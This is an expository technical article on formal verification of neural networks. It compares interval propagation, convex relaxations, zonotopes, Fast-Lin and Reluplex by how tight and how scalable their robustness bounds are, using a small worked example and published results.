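# Over-approximation in neural network verification and the trade-off between scale and tightness

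## What verification asks of a neural network, and which kinds of bound can answer

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region, including untested ones. A common approach is to compute an over-approximation, which is a set certain to contain every output the network can produce on the region, and possibly others. If every member of that set is acceptable, so is every real output. Researchers can compute such sets for large networks, but the sets that are quick to compute tend to be far too big. If a set includes unacceptable values that the network never produces, it can't prove the network correct. Three methods from 2018 handle this trade-off between scale and tightness differently. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) propagates more precise shapes through the network, Ruan and colleagues tighten bounds on the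 true range from both sides, and Wicker and colleagues search a grid of altered images for failures.

### Networks, adversarial examples and local robustness

A feed-forward network is a function built in layers. Each hidden layer takes the vector z from the layer before it, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. A very common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The layer then computes

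ReLU(Wz + b),

and the final layer usually omits the ReLU. Training chooses the weights and constants. After that the network is an ordinary deterministic function f from n input numbers to m output numbers, and a classifier with m classes answers with the class whose output is largest. Each ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so f is piecewise linear: once we know which neurons are active (positive input) and which are inactive, f collapses to a single linear formula. Exact verification rests on this fact.

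Small changes to an input can make a trained classifier mislabel it. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define an adversarial example as an altered input within a small distance d of an original whose label the network and a human agree on. A human would give both inputs the same label, but the network does not. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard-camera picture in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's classification of a traffic light from red to green. Nobody can write the human's judgement as a formula, so in practice every image close enough to the original is treated as the same image. The usual distance is the largest change to any one input number, though other norms are also used.

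The property that rules out adversarial examples near a given input is local robustness. For an input x with correct label c and a radius ε, it is the statement

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the largest output of f(x′) is output c.

The set of all such x′ is the input region. The survey by Huang and colleagues uses a slightly weaker definition, which only requires the network to assign the same label throughout the region, so a network that always assigns the same wrong label would still count as robust. Both definitions require the property to hold at every point in the region. The largest ε for which the network's answer stays constant is the maximum safe radius of x, in effect the distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently.

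Local robustness can also be stated numerically. The network predicts class c everywhere in the region exactly when, for each other class j, the minimum of f_c(x′) − f_j(x′) over the region is positive. Verification therefore means bounding the minimum of a piecewise linear function, and most of the field's work is on this task.

Testing cannot prove that a property holds throughout a region of inputs, since each test evaluates f at only one point. Gehr and colleagues count more than 10^1154 brightened versions of a single image of a handwritten digit. For comparison, a 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, and allowing thirty grey levels for each would give 30^784, or roughly 10^1158, images. Where inputs are real numbers, the region is infinite. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) discuss ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier certification work had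 run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but they judge this insufficient to show that a network version has no faulty behaviour between the tested points.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons is enough to show most of what follows:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1].

Its two hidden neurons come from the first layer of Kwiatkowska and Zhang's running example. Both are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be negative or positive within the input region, so neither can be replaced by a linear formula in advance. This leaves four cases, one for each combination of signs.

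- If both neurons are active, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
- If only the first is active, y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- If only the second is active, y = x1 − x2, again at most 2.
- If both are inactive, y = 0.

So y is at most 2, and it equals 2 along the whole edge x1 = 1. It is at least 0, because it is a sum of two non-negative terms, and it equals 0 at the origin. Since y is continuous, it takes every value in between, so its true range is [0, 2].

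The test question is whether y is always below 2.5. It is, since y never exceeds 2, and the example is useful for comparing which methods can prove this and how much computation they need.

### Bounds from above and from below

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound.

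Over-approximations give sound but incomplete verifiers. Suppose a method returns [0, 2.3] for the example network. The interval contains the true range and lies below 2.5, so the property holds. If the method returned [0, 3] instead, the interval would still be correct, but it would not show whether the property holds, because the values between 2.5 and 3 might be real outputs or might come only from the over-approximation.

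An under-approximation is a set of outputs the network is known to produce, such as those found by testing or by an attack, which is a deliberate search for a bad input. It can refute a property but cannot prove one. An attack on the example network might try x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.5, which gives y = 1.4 + 0.4 = 1.8. No allowed input gives a value above 2, but failing to find one by searching doesn't prove that none exists.

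Together the two kinds of set do more than either alone. Write L for the largest output that an attack has found and U for an upper bound that a sound method has proved. Then

L ≤ true maximum ≤ U.

The upper bound U exceeds the true maximum by at most U − L. If L = 1.8 and U = 2.3, the bound is loose by at most 0.5. The true maximum in this example is 2, so the actual gap is 0.3 and the remaining 0.2 is the attack's shortfall. For a network of realistic size, nobody knows the true maximum, so U − L is often the only available measure of tightness. However, a large U − L does not show whether the proof is loose or the attack is weak.

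The same reasoning applies to the maximum safe radius, with the upper and lower bounds swapped. A proof of robustness at some radius bounds the maximum safe radius from below, and an adversarial example bounds it from above. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues proved robustness at a radius of 0.025 around one test point and found an adversarial input at 0.05, so the maximum safe radius there lies between the two.

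### Exact answers by constraint solving

An exact verifier looks for an input that breaks the property. For the example network, it would search for x1 and x2 in [−1, 1] with y ≥ 2.5, and showing that no such pair exists would prove the property. The hand calculation above was an exact verification. Within each of its four cases the network is linear, so the search reduces to checking whether a set of linear constraints has a solution. This is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve in polynomial time, but the number of cases can reach 2^n for n ReLU neurons.

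Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to avoid checking most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. It is a satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula over, say, real numbers can be true. Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. It represents each ReLU neuron with two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after. The procedure lets these values temporarily violate the ReLU relation and repairs them later.

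The paper illustrates the procedure on a small network with one input and two hidden neurons, whose output equals its input on [0, 1]. The task is to find an input in [0, 1] whose output lies in [0.5, 1]. All variables start at zero, so the output is too small and the procedure raises it to 0.5. To keep the output equation true, the first neuron's value after the ReLU must also rise to 0.5. Its value before the ReLU is still 0, which violates the ReLU, so the procedure raises that to 0.5 too. This forces the input up to 0.5 and the second neuron's value before the ReLU down to −0.5. All constraints now hold, so the procedure has found an answer without splitting into cases.

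When repair does not settle a neuron, Reluplex splits it into two cases, one where the neuron is active and one where it is inactive, and examines both. In the experiments it did so only after repairing the same neuron five times. It also kept tightening the lower and upper bounds on the variables. If these bounds show that a neuron's value before activation must lie on one side of zero, the neuron needs no split. Katz and colleagues report that after splits on about 10 per cent of the neurons, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. Such bounds are over-approximations, so exact solvers also depend on over-approximation, and they run faster when the bounds are tight.

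Mixed-integer linear programming reaches the same end by another encoding. Huang and colleagues set out a version due to Lomuscio and Maganti. For a neuron with before-value a and after-value z, it adds a switch t that must be 0 or 1 and requires

z ≥ a, z ≥ 0, z ≤ a + M·t, z ≤ M·(1 − t),

where M is a large constant. With t = 0 the constraints force z = a, the active case; with t = 1 they force z = 0. An optimiser can then maximise y directly. For the example network M = 2 is large enough, since neither before-value leaves [−2, 2]. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that suitable constants exist for every neuron in general only if the input region bounds each input, so here too someone has to supply bounds before the exact calculation can begin.

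The ACAS Xu prototype consists of 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. On eight simple queries with a four-hour limit, none of the general-purpose SMT solvers that Katz and colleagues tried solved more than two, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Harder properties took far longer. One states that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, in a total of 394,517 seconds (about four and a half days) and 1.5 million case splits, and ran out of time on the other four. For another property, it found a real counterexample, which confirmed a fault already seen in simulation.

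Proof time also depends on the size of the input region. At one test point where the network was robust at every radius tried, the proof took 6 seconds for a radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds for a radius of 0.1. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. But a network of 300 neurons is very small compared with an image classifier that has millions.

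### Why exactness is expensive

There is a theoretical reason for these running times. Katz and colleagues argued that the search for a violating input is NP-complete, which puts it among a large class of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in the worst case. Their argument encodes 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of making a list of clauses true, where each clause joins three true-or-false variables (or their negations) by "or". Let an input of 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Negation is 1 − x, and the expression

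1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

equals 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all are 0. Add up the results for n clauses, and the sum can reach n only if some assignment makes every clause true. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the network's output can reach n could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

The proof published by Katz and colleagues had two gaps. Inputs to a network are real numbers, so the construction must exclude values such as 1/2. Katz and colleagues tried to do this by requiring that ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) lie between 0 and a small ε, but Sälzer and Lange observed that x = 1/2 meets this requirement because both terms are zero there. They instead require that ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) equal exactly 1/2, which is true only at 0 and 1. They also repaired the argument that a proposed solution is quick to check. The original proof relies on guessing a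 violating input but doesn't show that one of manageable length exists. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are active, then use a linear program to check whether any violating input produces that pattern.

So the result stands, and the repaired proof is more informative than the original. The difficulty comes entirely from determining which neurons are on and which are off. If the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, however large the linear part of the network. But Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

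When an attack finds a violating input, it is easy to confirm by running the network on it. But nobody knows how to certify the absence of violating inputs with a proof that is always short, and most complexity theorists doubt that this is possible.

Size can be measured by the number of neurons, but Huang and colleagues note that Ruan and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of input dimensions, because their method works by varying the input. The problem is hard by that measure too. Five years later, *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction between methods for checking local robustness. Some are limited in the number of neurons they can handle, and others in the number of input dimensions they can vary. A method that can handle a huge network may therefore still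 be able to alter only a few pixels of each image.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Exact verification is out of reach for most networks, so it matters what a method guarantees instead. Huang and colleagues sort verification methods by the type of guarantee they provide.

An exact guarantee, also called "deterministic", establishes whether the property holds. Reluplex and the mixed-integer encodings provide this kind of guarantee, and both give the answer "yes" to the question about the example network.

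A one-sided guarantee is a bound in one direction, such as an upper bound on y. A bound of 2.3 proves the property. If the bound is 3, the user learns only that y never exceeds 3, and running the same calculation for longer will not tighten it. According to the survey, methods of this type can handle networks of up to about 10,000 hidden neurons.

Converging bounds enclose the true value from both sides and tighten as the computation proceeds. On the example network, the interval around the maximum would shrink towards 2, and the verifier can answer the question as soon as the upper end drops below 2.5. This takes longer when the threshold is closer to the true maximum. If the question were whether y ever exceeds 2, an upper bound that approached 2 without reaching it would never provide an answer.

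A statistical guarantee attaches a probability to the claim. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from the region all give y below 2.5, then with 95 per cent confidence fewer than one input in a thousand violates the property. That may be good enough for random faults, but it is weak against an adversary who searches for the exceptions. Bensalem and colleagues nevertheless recommend aiming for statistical guarantees in safety-critical systems, arguing that existing methods do not deliver provable ones for systems of realistic size and complexity.

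The survey's comparison table lists Gehr and colleagues under one-sided bounds, and both Ruan and colleagues and Wicker and colleagues under converging bounds. The first placement is straightforward. The other two methods both rely on a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input, but they use it differently. Ruan and colleagues use it to compute a lower bound at every stage, so their method has both a lower and an upper bound from the start. The method of Wicker and colleagues generates altered images and checks them one at a time, which by itself only finds failures and so gives an under-approximation. The survey's chapter on testing also describes it this way, and adds that it becomes an exhaustive search with a provable guarantee once the grid is fine enough relative to the Lipschitz constant. Without that condition, the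 search is a test, and finding no failure does not prove that none exists.

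## Why over-approximation is cheap and why its bounds are loose

An over-approximation passes one simple set through the network to cover every combination of active and inactive neurons at once, instead of checking each combination separately. The computation required therefore grows with the size of the network, much as it does for running the network. But this set rarely matches the true one, so each layer can add values that the network never produces. For example, the network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) has a true range of [0, 2], but three standard methods give bounds too loose to prove that y stays below 2.5.

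### Interval propagation

The simplest set is a box, which gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound and keeps no record of how the neurons vary together. Interval propagation computes the box for each layer from the box for the layer before. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe a box by its centre μ (the midpoints of the intervals) and its radius r (half their widths). An affine layer, which multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector b, turns these into

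μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. The absolute values are there because the extreme value of each output occurs when every input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes that output furthest. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

The method needs two matrix multiplications for each affine layer, while ordinary evaluation needs one. Gowal and colleagues therefore estimate that it takes about as much computation as two forward passes, where a forward pass is one evaluation of the network on one input. They used the method on a network with 230,000 hidden neurons, while the networks verified with Reluplex had 300 each.

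In the example network both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. Each neuron's input is a sum or difference of the two, so its radius is 1 + 1 = 2 and its interval is [−2, 2]. ReLU turns this into [0, 2], and adding the two neurons gives

y ∈ [0, 4].

y can reach 4 only if both neurons output 2 on the same input. The first neuron outputs 2 only at x1 = x2 = 1, where the second outputs 0. The box does not capture this because it treats the two neurons as if they had separate inputs.

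Gowal and colleagues recover some of the lost tightness at the last layer. Suppose the two neurons output a1 and a2, and a classifier has scores f1 = a1 + a2 and f2 = a1. Separate intervals for the scores are [0, 4] and [0, 2], which place their difference in [−2, 4]. Subtracting the formulas first gives f1 − f2 = a2, which lies in [0, 2]. This works only when no nonlinear operation comes between the layer and the property.

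### The triangle relaxation

A relaxation replaces an exact nonlinear constraint with a looser one that is easier to compute with. Take an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, and call its output a. Between those bounds the graph of ReLU consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from there to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with those three corners. Two of its sides are a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. The third is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which has slope u/(u − l), so the relaxation adds

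a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Stable neurons need no relaxation, since a = z or a = 0 throughout the region. Every constraint is now linear, so a linear program can bound the output without the on-off switches of the exact encoding. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, credit this relaxation to Rüdiger Ehlers and prove that it is the tightest convex relaxation of the relation between z and a.

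In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so the third side is a ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons' constraints gives

y = a1 + a2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x2 terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. The linear program reaches the upper bound of 3 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where both neurons have input 1 and the triangle allows each an output of 1.5, although ReLU gives 1. Since a1 ≥ 0 and a2 ≥ 0, y is also at least 0, so the resulting interval is [0, 3].

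The triangle depends on the bounds l and u. Interval propagation finds them exactly in the first layer, but in later layers, computing the tightest available bounds requires solving two linear programs per neuron, one for l and one for u. Salman and colleagues note that practical networks can have millions of neurons.

### The zonotope rule and Fast-Lin

A zonotope can track dependence between neurons with less computation. It is a centrally symmetric convex shape written as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms, each ranging over [−1, 1]. Different neurons can share an error term, which captures how they vary together. Affine layers add no approximation error. In the example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so the neurons' inputs are e1 + e2 and e1 − e2.

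An unstable ReLU does lose something, since its graph is bent and a triangle is not centrally symmetric. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, enclose the graph between two parallel lines and choose the slope that makes the enclosed area smallest. That slope is again u/(u − l), and their system, DeepZ, sets

a = λz + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

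Here e_new is a fresh error term that belongs to this neuron alone. The resulting parallelogram has area −ul, exactly twice that of the triangle. For the example λ and μ are both 1/2, so

a1 = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2,
a2 = (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2,
y = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2,

which ranges over [−1, 3]. The upper bound matches the triangle's because the upper line is the same. The lower bound is worse than the one from plain intervals. A sum of two ReLUs can't be negative, but the lower line a ≥ z/2 permits a negative output whenever z is negative.

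Fast-Lin, a method that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, introduced, uses the same pair of lines without the error terms. It works backwards from the output. To bound the output from above, it replaces each unstable neuron with its upper line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative. What remains is a linear function A·x + d of the input. When each input may move by up to ε from x0, its maximum is

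A·x0 + d + ε(|A1| + |A2| + …),

so no solver is necessary. On the example network the upper function is x1 + 2 and the lower one is x1, which gives [−1, 3] again. In a deeper network Fast-Lin first computes l and u for each layer in turn by treating that layer as the output. A binary search then finds the largest ε for which the lower bound on f_c − f_j stays positive for every wrong class j. Singh and colleagues found Fast-Lin and DeepZ equally precise in their experiments. They found the zonotope-based AI2 system, the subject of the next section, slower and markedly less precise, because it handles ReLU by a more generic rule.

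| Method | Bounds on y |
|---|---|
| Interval propagation | [0, 4] |
| Triangle relaxation, solved exactly | [0, 3] |
| Zonotope rule or Fast-Lin | [−1, 3] |
| True range | [0, 2] |

The lower bound of −1 is easy to improve. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) combines intervals with linear bounds by taking the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound at each layer, which gives [0, 3] here. Salman and colleagues point out that the lower line may have any slope from 0 to 1, and that the later methods CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope separately for each neuron. A slope of 0 for both neurons also gives [0, 3]. Neither change lowers the upper bound of 3, which has to fall below 2.5 to settle the question.

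### Two sources of loss

Interval propagation and the triangle relaxation both give loose bounds, but for different reasons. In the example, interval propagation bounds each hidden neuron exactly, since each takes every value from 0 to 2. Its output bounds are loose only because it ignores the dependence between these neurons, which would happen even without ReLUs. If we remove the ReLUs, the network computes y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which lies in [−2, 2], but interval propagation returns [−4, 4]. The zonotope and the linear program both return exactly [−2, 2] for this network.

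With the ReLUs back in place, the linear program still relates both neurons' inputs to x1 and x2 exactly, so its excess comes from relaxing the neurons. An input of 1 lies three-quarters of the way from −2 to 2, so the triangle allows an output of 1.5, three-quarters of the output at 2. When both neurons output 1.5, the program is in effect averaging over cases that include both inputs being 2 at once, which no choice of x1 and x2 can produce. The pairs (z1, z2) that can occur satisfy |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, a diamond inside the square of input ranges used to build the two triangles.

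The two sources of looseness are not fully independent, because relaxing neurons one at a time also discards information about which inputs can occur together. Salman and colleagues list this first among the causes. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A shape that records linear dependence removes the interval method's loss on affine layers, but some relaxation loss remains as long as there are unstable neurons.

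### How the excess grows with width, depth and region size

Width alone can make intervals very loose. If two affine layers have no ReLU between them, n neurons in the middle and random weights centred on zero, the effect of one input on one output is a sum of n products of weights. Positive and negative products largely cancel, so the typical size of the sum grows like √n. Interval propagation adds the absolute values of these products, so its total grows like n. For normally distributed weights, the ratio of the true radius to the computed one is √(π/2)/√n. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) gives 0.056 for n = 500, the width of the last hidden layer in a network that researchers often use for such tests, which means the computed intervals are about 18 times too wide.

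The same paper proves that in a linear network with L layers, the ratio is at most its two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. With six layers of width 500, the bound is 0.056³, so the intervals are at least 5,700 times too wide. These figures compare average radii in untrained networks. Because the networks have no ReLUs to relax, all of the looseness comes from ignoring dependencies between neurons.

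With ReLUs included, *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) finds that under a common weight initialization scheme, interval widths grow by a factor of √n/4 per layer. For the largest layer in its experiments, with n = 32,768, the factor is 45.25. At n = 1,024 it would be 8, and five such layers would widen the intervals 32,768-fold. This factor is weaker evidence of looseness than the ratio above because it doesn't compare the computed interval to the true range. Training can greatly change how loose the bounds are, and Tang's analysis likewise concludes that the tightness of linear bounds depends heavily on the trained network.

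Methods that track dependencies avoid much of this growth, but their errors still compound across layers because a loose bound in one layer widens the interval [l, u] in the next. The triangle relaxation's largest error, at z = 0, is −ul/(u − l), which increases as either end of the interval moves away from zero. Wider bounds also make some stable neurons appear unstable, and each of these adds its own relaxation error.

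A larger input region also loosens the bounds. If the example network's region is centred at x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0 and each input can vary by up to ε, both neurons stay active until ε passes 0.25, and the triangle and zonotope bounds are exact up to that point.

| ε | True maximum | Triangle or zonotope | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.75 | 5 |

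Doubling the radius from 0.5 to 1 triples the excess of the triangle bound, from 0.25 to 0.75. Singh and colleagues report that the zonotope method DeepZ also slows down as ε grows, because more neurons become unstable and each one adds an error term.

To measure how far Fast-Lin falls short on trained networks, Weng and colleagues compared the radius it could certify with the distance at which an attack found an adversarial example. They used 100 test images per network, drawn from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Both the radius and the distance are measured as the largest change in any pixel.

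| Network | Certified radius | Attack distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 | 0.0309 | 0.0806 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.0229 | 0.0811 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0308 | 0.1291 | 4.2 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0222 | 0.1484 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0082 | 0.1303 | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0017 | 0.0235 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | 0.0009 | 0.0187 | 20.7 |
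| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0013 | 0.0218 | 16.3 |

The three MNIST networks of width 1,024 give the cleanest comparison, and their ratio almost quadruples from two layers to four. The CIFAR-10 networks differ from them in data as well as size.

Part of each ratio may come from the attack overestimating the maximum safe radius. Reluplex could compute the exact radius for the two smallest networks. The attack's estimates there were 4 and 19 per cent too high, while the certified radius was too small by factors of 2.5 and 3.0. Exact values are not available for the larger networks, but CLEVER, a sampling-based estimate without a guarantee, put the radius for the four-layer MNIST network at 0.079, nearly ten times what Fast-Lin could prove. CLEVER's estimates were too low on both small networks, so most of the gap on the four-layer network probably also comes from Fast-Lin's loose bound.

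Fast-Lin was still a large improvement. It took 2.25 seconds per image on the four-layer network, using one processor core. An older bound, which multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, certified a radius of only 0.00001 on the same network.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Fast-Lin does not solve the linear program exactly, but the results of Weng and colleagues suggest that a better solver would not close the gap between the certified radius and the attack distance. On the two-layer MNIST network of width 1,024, linear programming took 133 times as long as Fast-Lin and raised the certified radius from 0.0308 to 0.0339, still well below the attack distance of 0.129.

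Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of verifiers, including interval propagation, Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, relax one layer's nonlinearity at a time, and that none of them can give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation solved exactly. They proved that the same limit applies to verifiers that work on the dual problem, a companion optimisation problem in which every candidate solution yields a valid bound. They named this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

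"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" measured how far the barrier is from the exact answer. It solved linear programs for the tightest lower and upper bounds, l and u, of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then solved one more program for each wrong class. The experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes.

One experiment bounded the robust error on the MNIST test set, meaning the share of images that the network misclassifies either unchanged or after some allowed change. Attacks give a lower bound on this share, and proofs give an upper bound. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts the input in the direction that most increases the network's error. An exact mixed-integer solver had up to an hour per problem, and it also left a range where it ran out of time. The "quick bound"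 in the table comes from a fast method by Wong and Kolter that computes layer bounds as Fast-Lin does. All the networks shown have two hidden layers of 100 neurons.

| Training | ε | PGD lower bound | Exact solver | Best single-neuron relaxation | Quick bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
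| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To suit the quick bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| To suit the quick bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the network in the third row, the best possible relaxation left 61.59 per cent of images without a proof of robustness, although the exact solver showed that at most 34.37 per cent were vulnerable. Salman and colleagues ran seven such tests on networks with ordinary or adversarial training. In every test, solving the relaxation exactly removed less than half of the quick bound's excess over the true error, even if the true error is at the top of the exact solver's range.

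Networks trained to suit the quick bound behaved differently. For one such network, at ε = 0.3, the exact relaxation removed almost all the excess, although the network misclassified 39 per cent of unaltered images. The barrier therefore depends on both the method and the network, so some researchers change the network rather than the method, a strategy covered in a later section.

The other experiment bounded the maximum safe radius. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, PGD succeeded at distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was 1.5 to 2. This evidence is weaker because the amount of computation limited the test to ten images per dataset, and because PGD gives only an upper bound on the maximum safe radius.

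The barrier applies to methods that relax the step from z to a by itself. Salman and colleagues suggested that a method could get past it by relaxing an affine layer and the ReLUs that follow it as one function. The example network shows why this helps. Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, two more inequalities hold:

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

Each inequality involves only one neuron, but it uses that neuron's inputs separately and not just their sum. Adding the inequalities gives y ≤ 2, which is exact and proves that y stays below 2.5.

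*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses inequalities of this kind in two verification algorithms. The faster one propagates bounds through the network without a linear-programming solver, and in the paper's experiments it outperformed the strongest method possible under the old barrier. The limit that Salman and colleagues measured therefore applies to the family of methods they studied, not to single-neuron relaxations in general. Relaxing several neurons jointly or splitting unstable neurons into cases can also overcome this limit, and a later section discusses how much computation these approaches require.

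### Why no fast method can promise a close bound on every network

A different kind of limit applies to every efficient algorithm, whatever relaxation it uses. Let r0 be the maximum safe radius, which Weng and colleagues call the minimum adversarial distortion, and let r be the radius that an algorithm certifies. The approximation ratio r0/r measures how far the certificate falls short. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for ReLU networks with n neurons when distance is the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs (the ℓ1 norm). The o(1) term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the result rules out a guarantee of 0.99 ln n. That expression is about 9 for 10,000 neurons, but the theorem concerns growth with n and doesn't give a bound for any particular network size.

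Nearly all complexity theorists accept the assumption that P ≠ NP, which means that problems such as 3-SAT have no polynomial-time algorithm. Weng and colleagues extend the result to some running times that grow faster than any polynomial by using the stronger exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. If this hypothesis is true, then for some constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm that runs in 2^(o(n^c)) time can give the guarantee.

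The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a given list so that together they contain every element. Earlier work had shown that set cover is hard to approximate within the same logarithmic factor. In the simpler version of the proof every input is 0 or 1. Each set becomes an input u_j, and each element becomes a hidden unit

v_i = 1 − ReLU(1 − (sum of u_j over the sets that contain element i)).

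Each input represents a set, and setting it to 1 chooses that set. For each element i, the network computes v_i with the expression that encoded "or" in the proof that exact verification is NP-complete, so v_i equals 1 only if some chosen set contains the element. The output is ReLU(v_1 + … + v_n − n + 1), which is positive only when every element is covered. When all inputs are 0, the output is 0. Changing an input to 1 increases the distance from this starting point by 1, so the smallest distance that makes the output positive equals the number of sets in the smallest cover. With elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3}, that distance is 2. An algorithm with a guaranteed approximation of the distance would therefore also approximate set cover. The version for real-valued inputs adds a hidden neuron for each input.

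The theorem covers only the ℓ1 distance, while the tables above limit the largest change to any single input value. It is also a worst-case result, and its proof uses networks built to encode a hard puzzle. It therefore does not explain why Fast-Lin fell short by a factor of 16 on a digit classifier. The theorem allows for a fast method that is tight on most networks people train, but such a method could not guarantee that tightness for all networks under the ℓ1 distance.

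## Carrying more precise shapes through the network (Gehr et al. 2018)

AI2 tries to prove more properties than a box over-approximation can by passing a more precise shape through the network. Gehr and colleagues call the method "sound, but incomplete", since it still fails to prove some true properties. They chose to give up completeness because exact solvers such as Reluplex, which could in principle settle every question, slowed down badly beyond several hundred neurons. They also knew of no sound verifier that could handle convolutional networks.

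AI2 uses abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving facts about computer programs without running them. Once someone has worked out how each type of layer acts on shapes in general, a user can swap boxes for zonotopes or polyhedra, depending on how much computation they want to use for precision.

### Abstract interpretation

Let f be a function, X a set of inputs and C a set of acceptable outputs. The goal is to show that f(x) lies in C for every x in X. Since X may be infinite, abstract interpretation works with an abstract element, a finite description of a shape that contains X. An abstract domain is a family of such descriptions, for example all boxes. The abstraction function α maps a set of points to an abstract element that covers it, and the concretisation function γ maps an abstract element to the set of all points in its shape.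 For boxes, α finds a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate, and γ returns every point within those bounds.

Each function f in the network then needs an abstract transformer T#, which maps shapes to shapes. The transformer is sound if, for every abstract element a,

{f(x) : x in γ(a)} ⊆ γ(T#(a)).

A transformer for f is sound if its output shape contains every point that f can produce from the input shape. Sound transformers remain sound when we chain them. If the first layer's output shape covers all its real outputs, and the second transformer covers everything reachable from that shape, the final shape covers every output of the two layers together. We therefore need to prove soundness only once for each type of layer. AI2 then intersects the final shape with the negation of the property. If the intersection is empty, the property holds.

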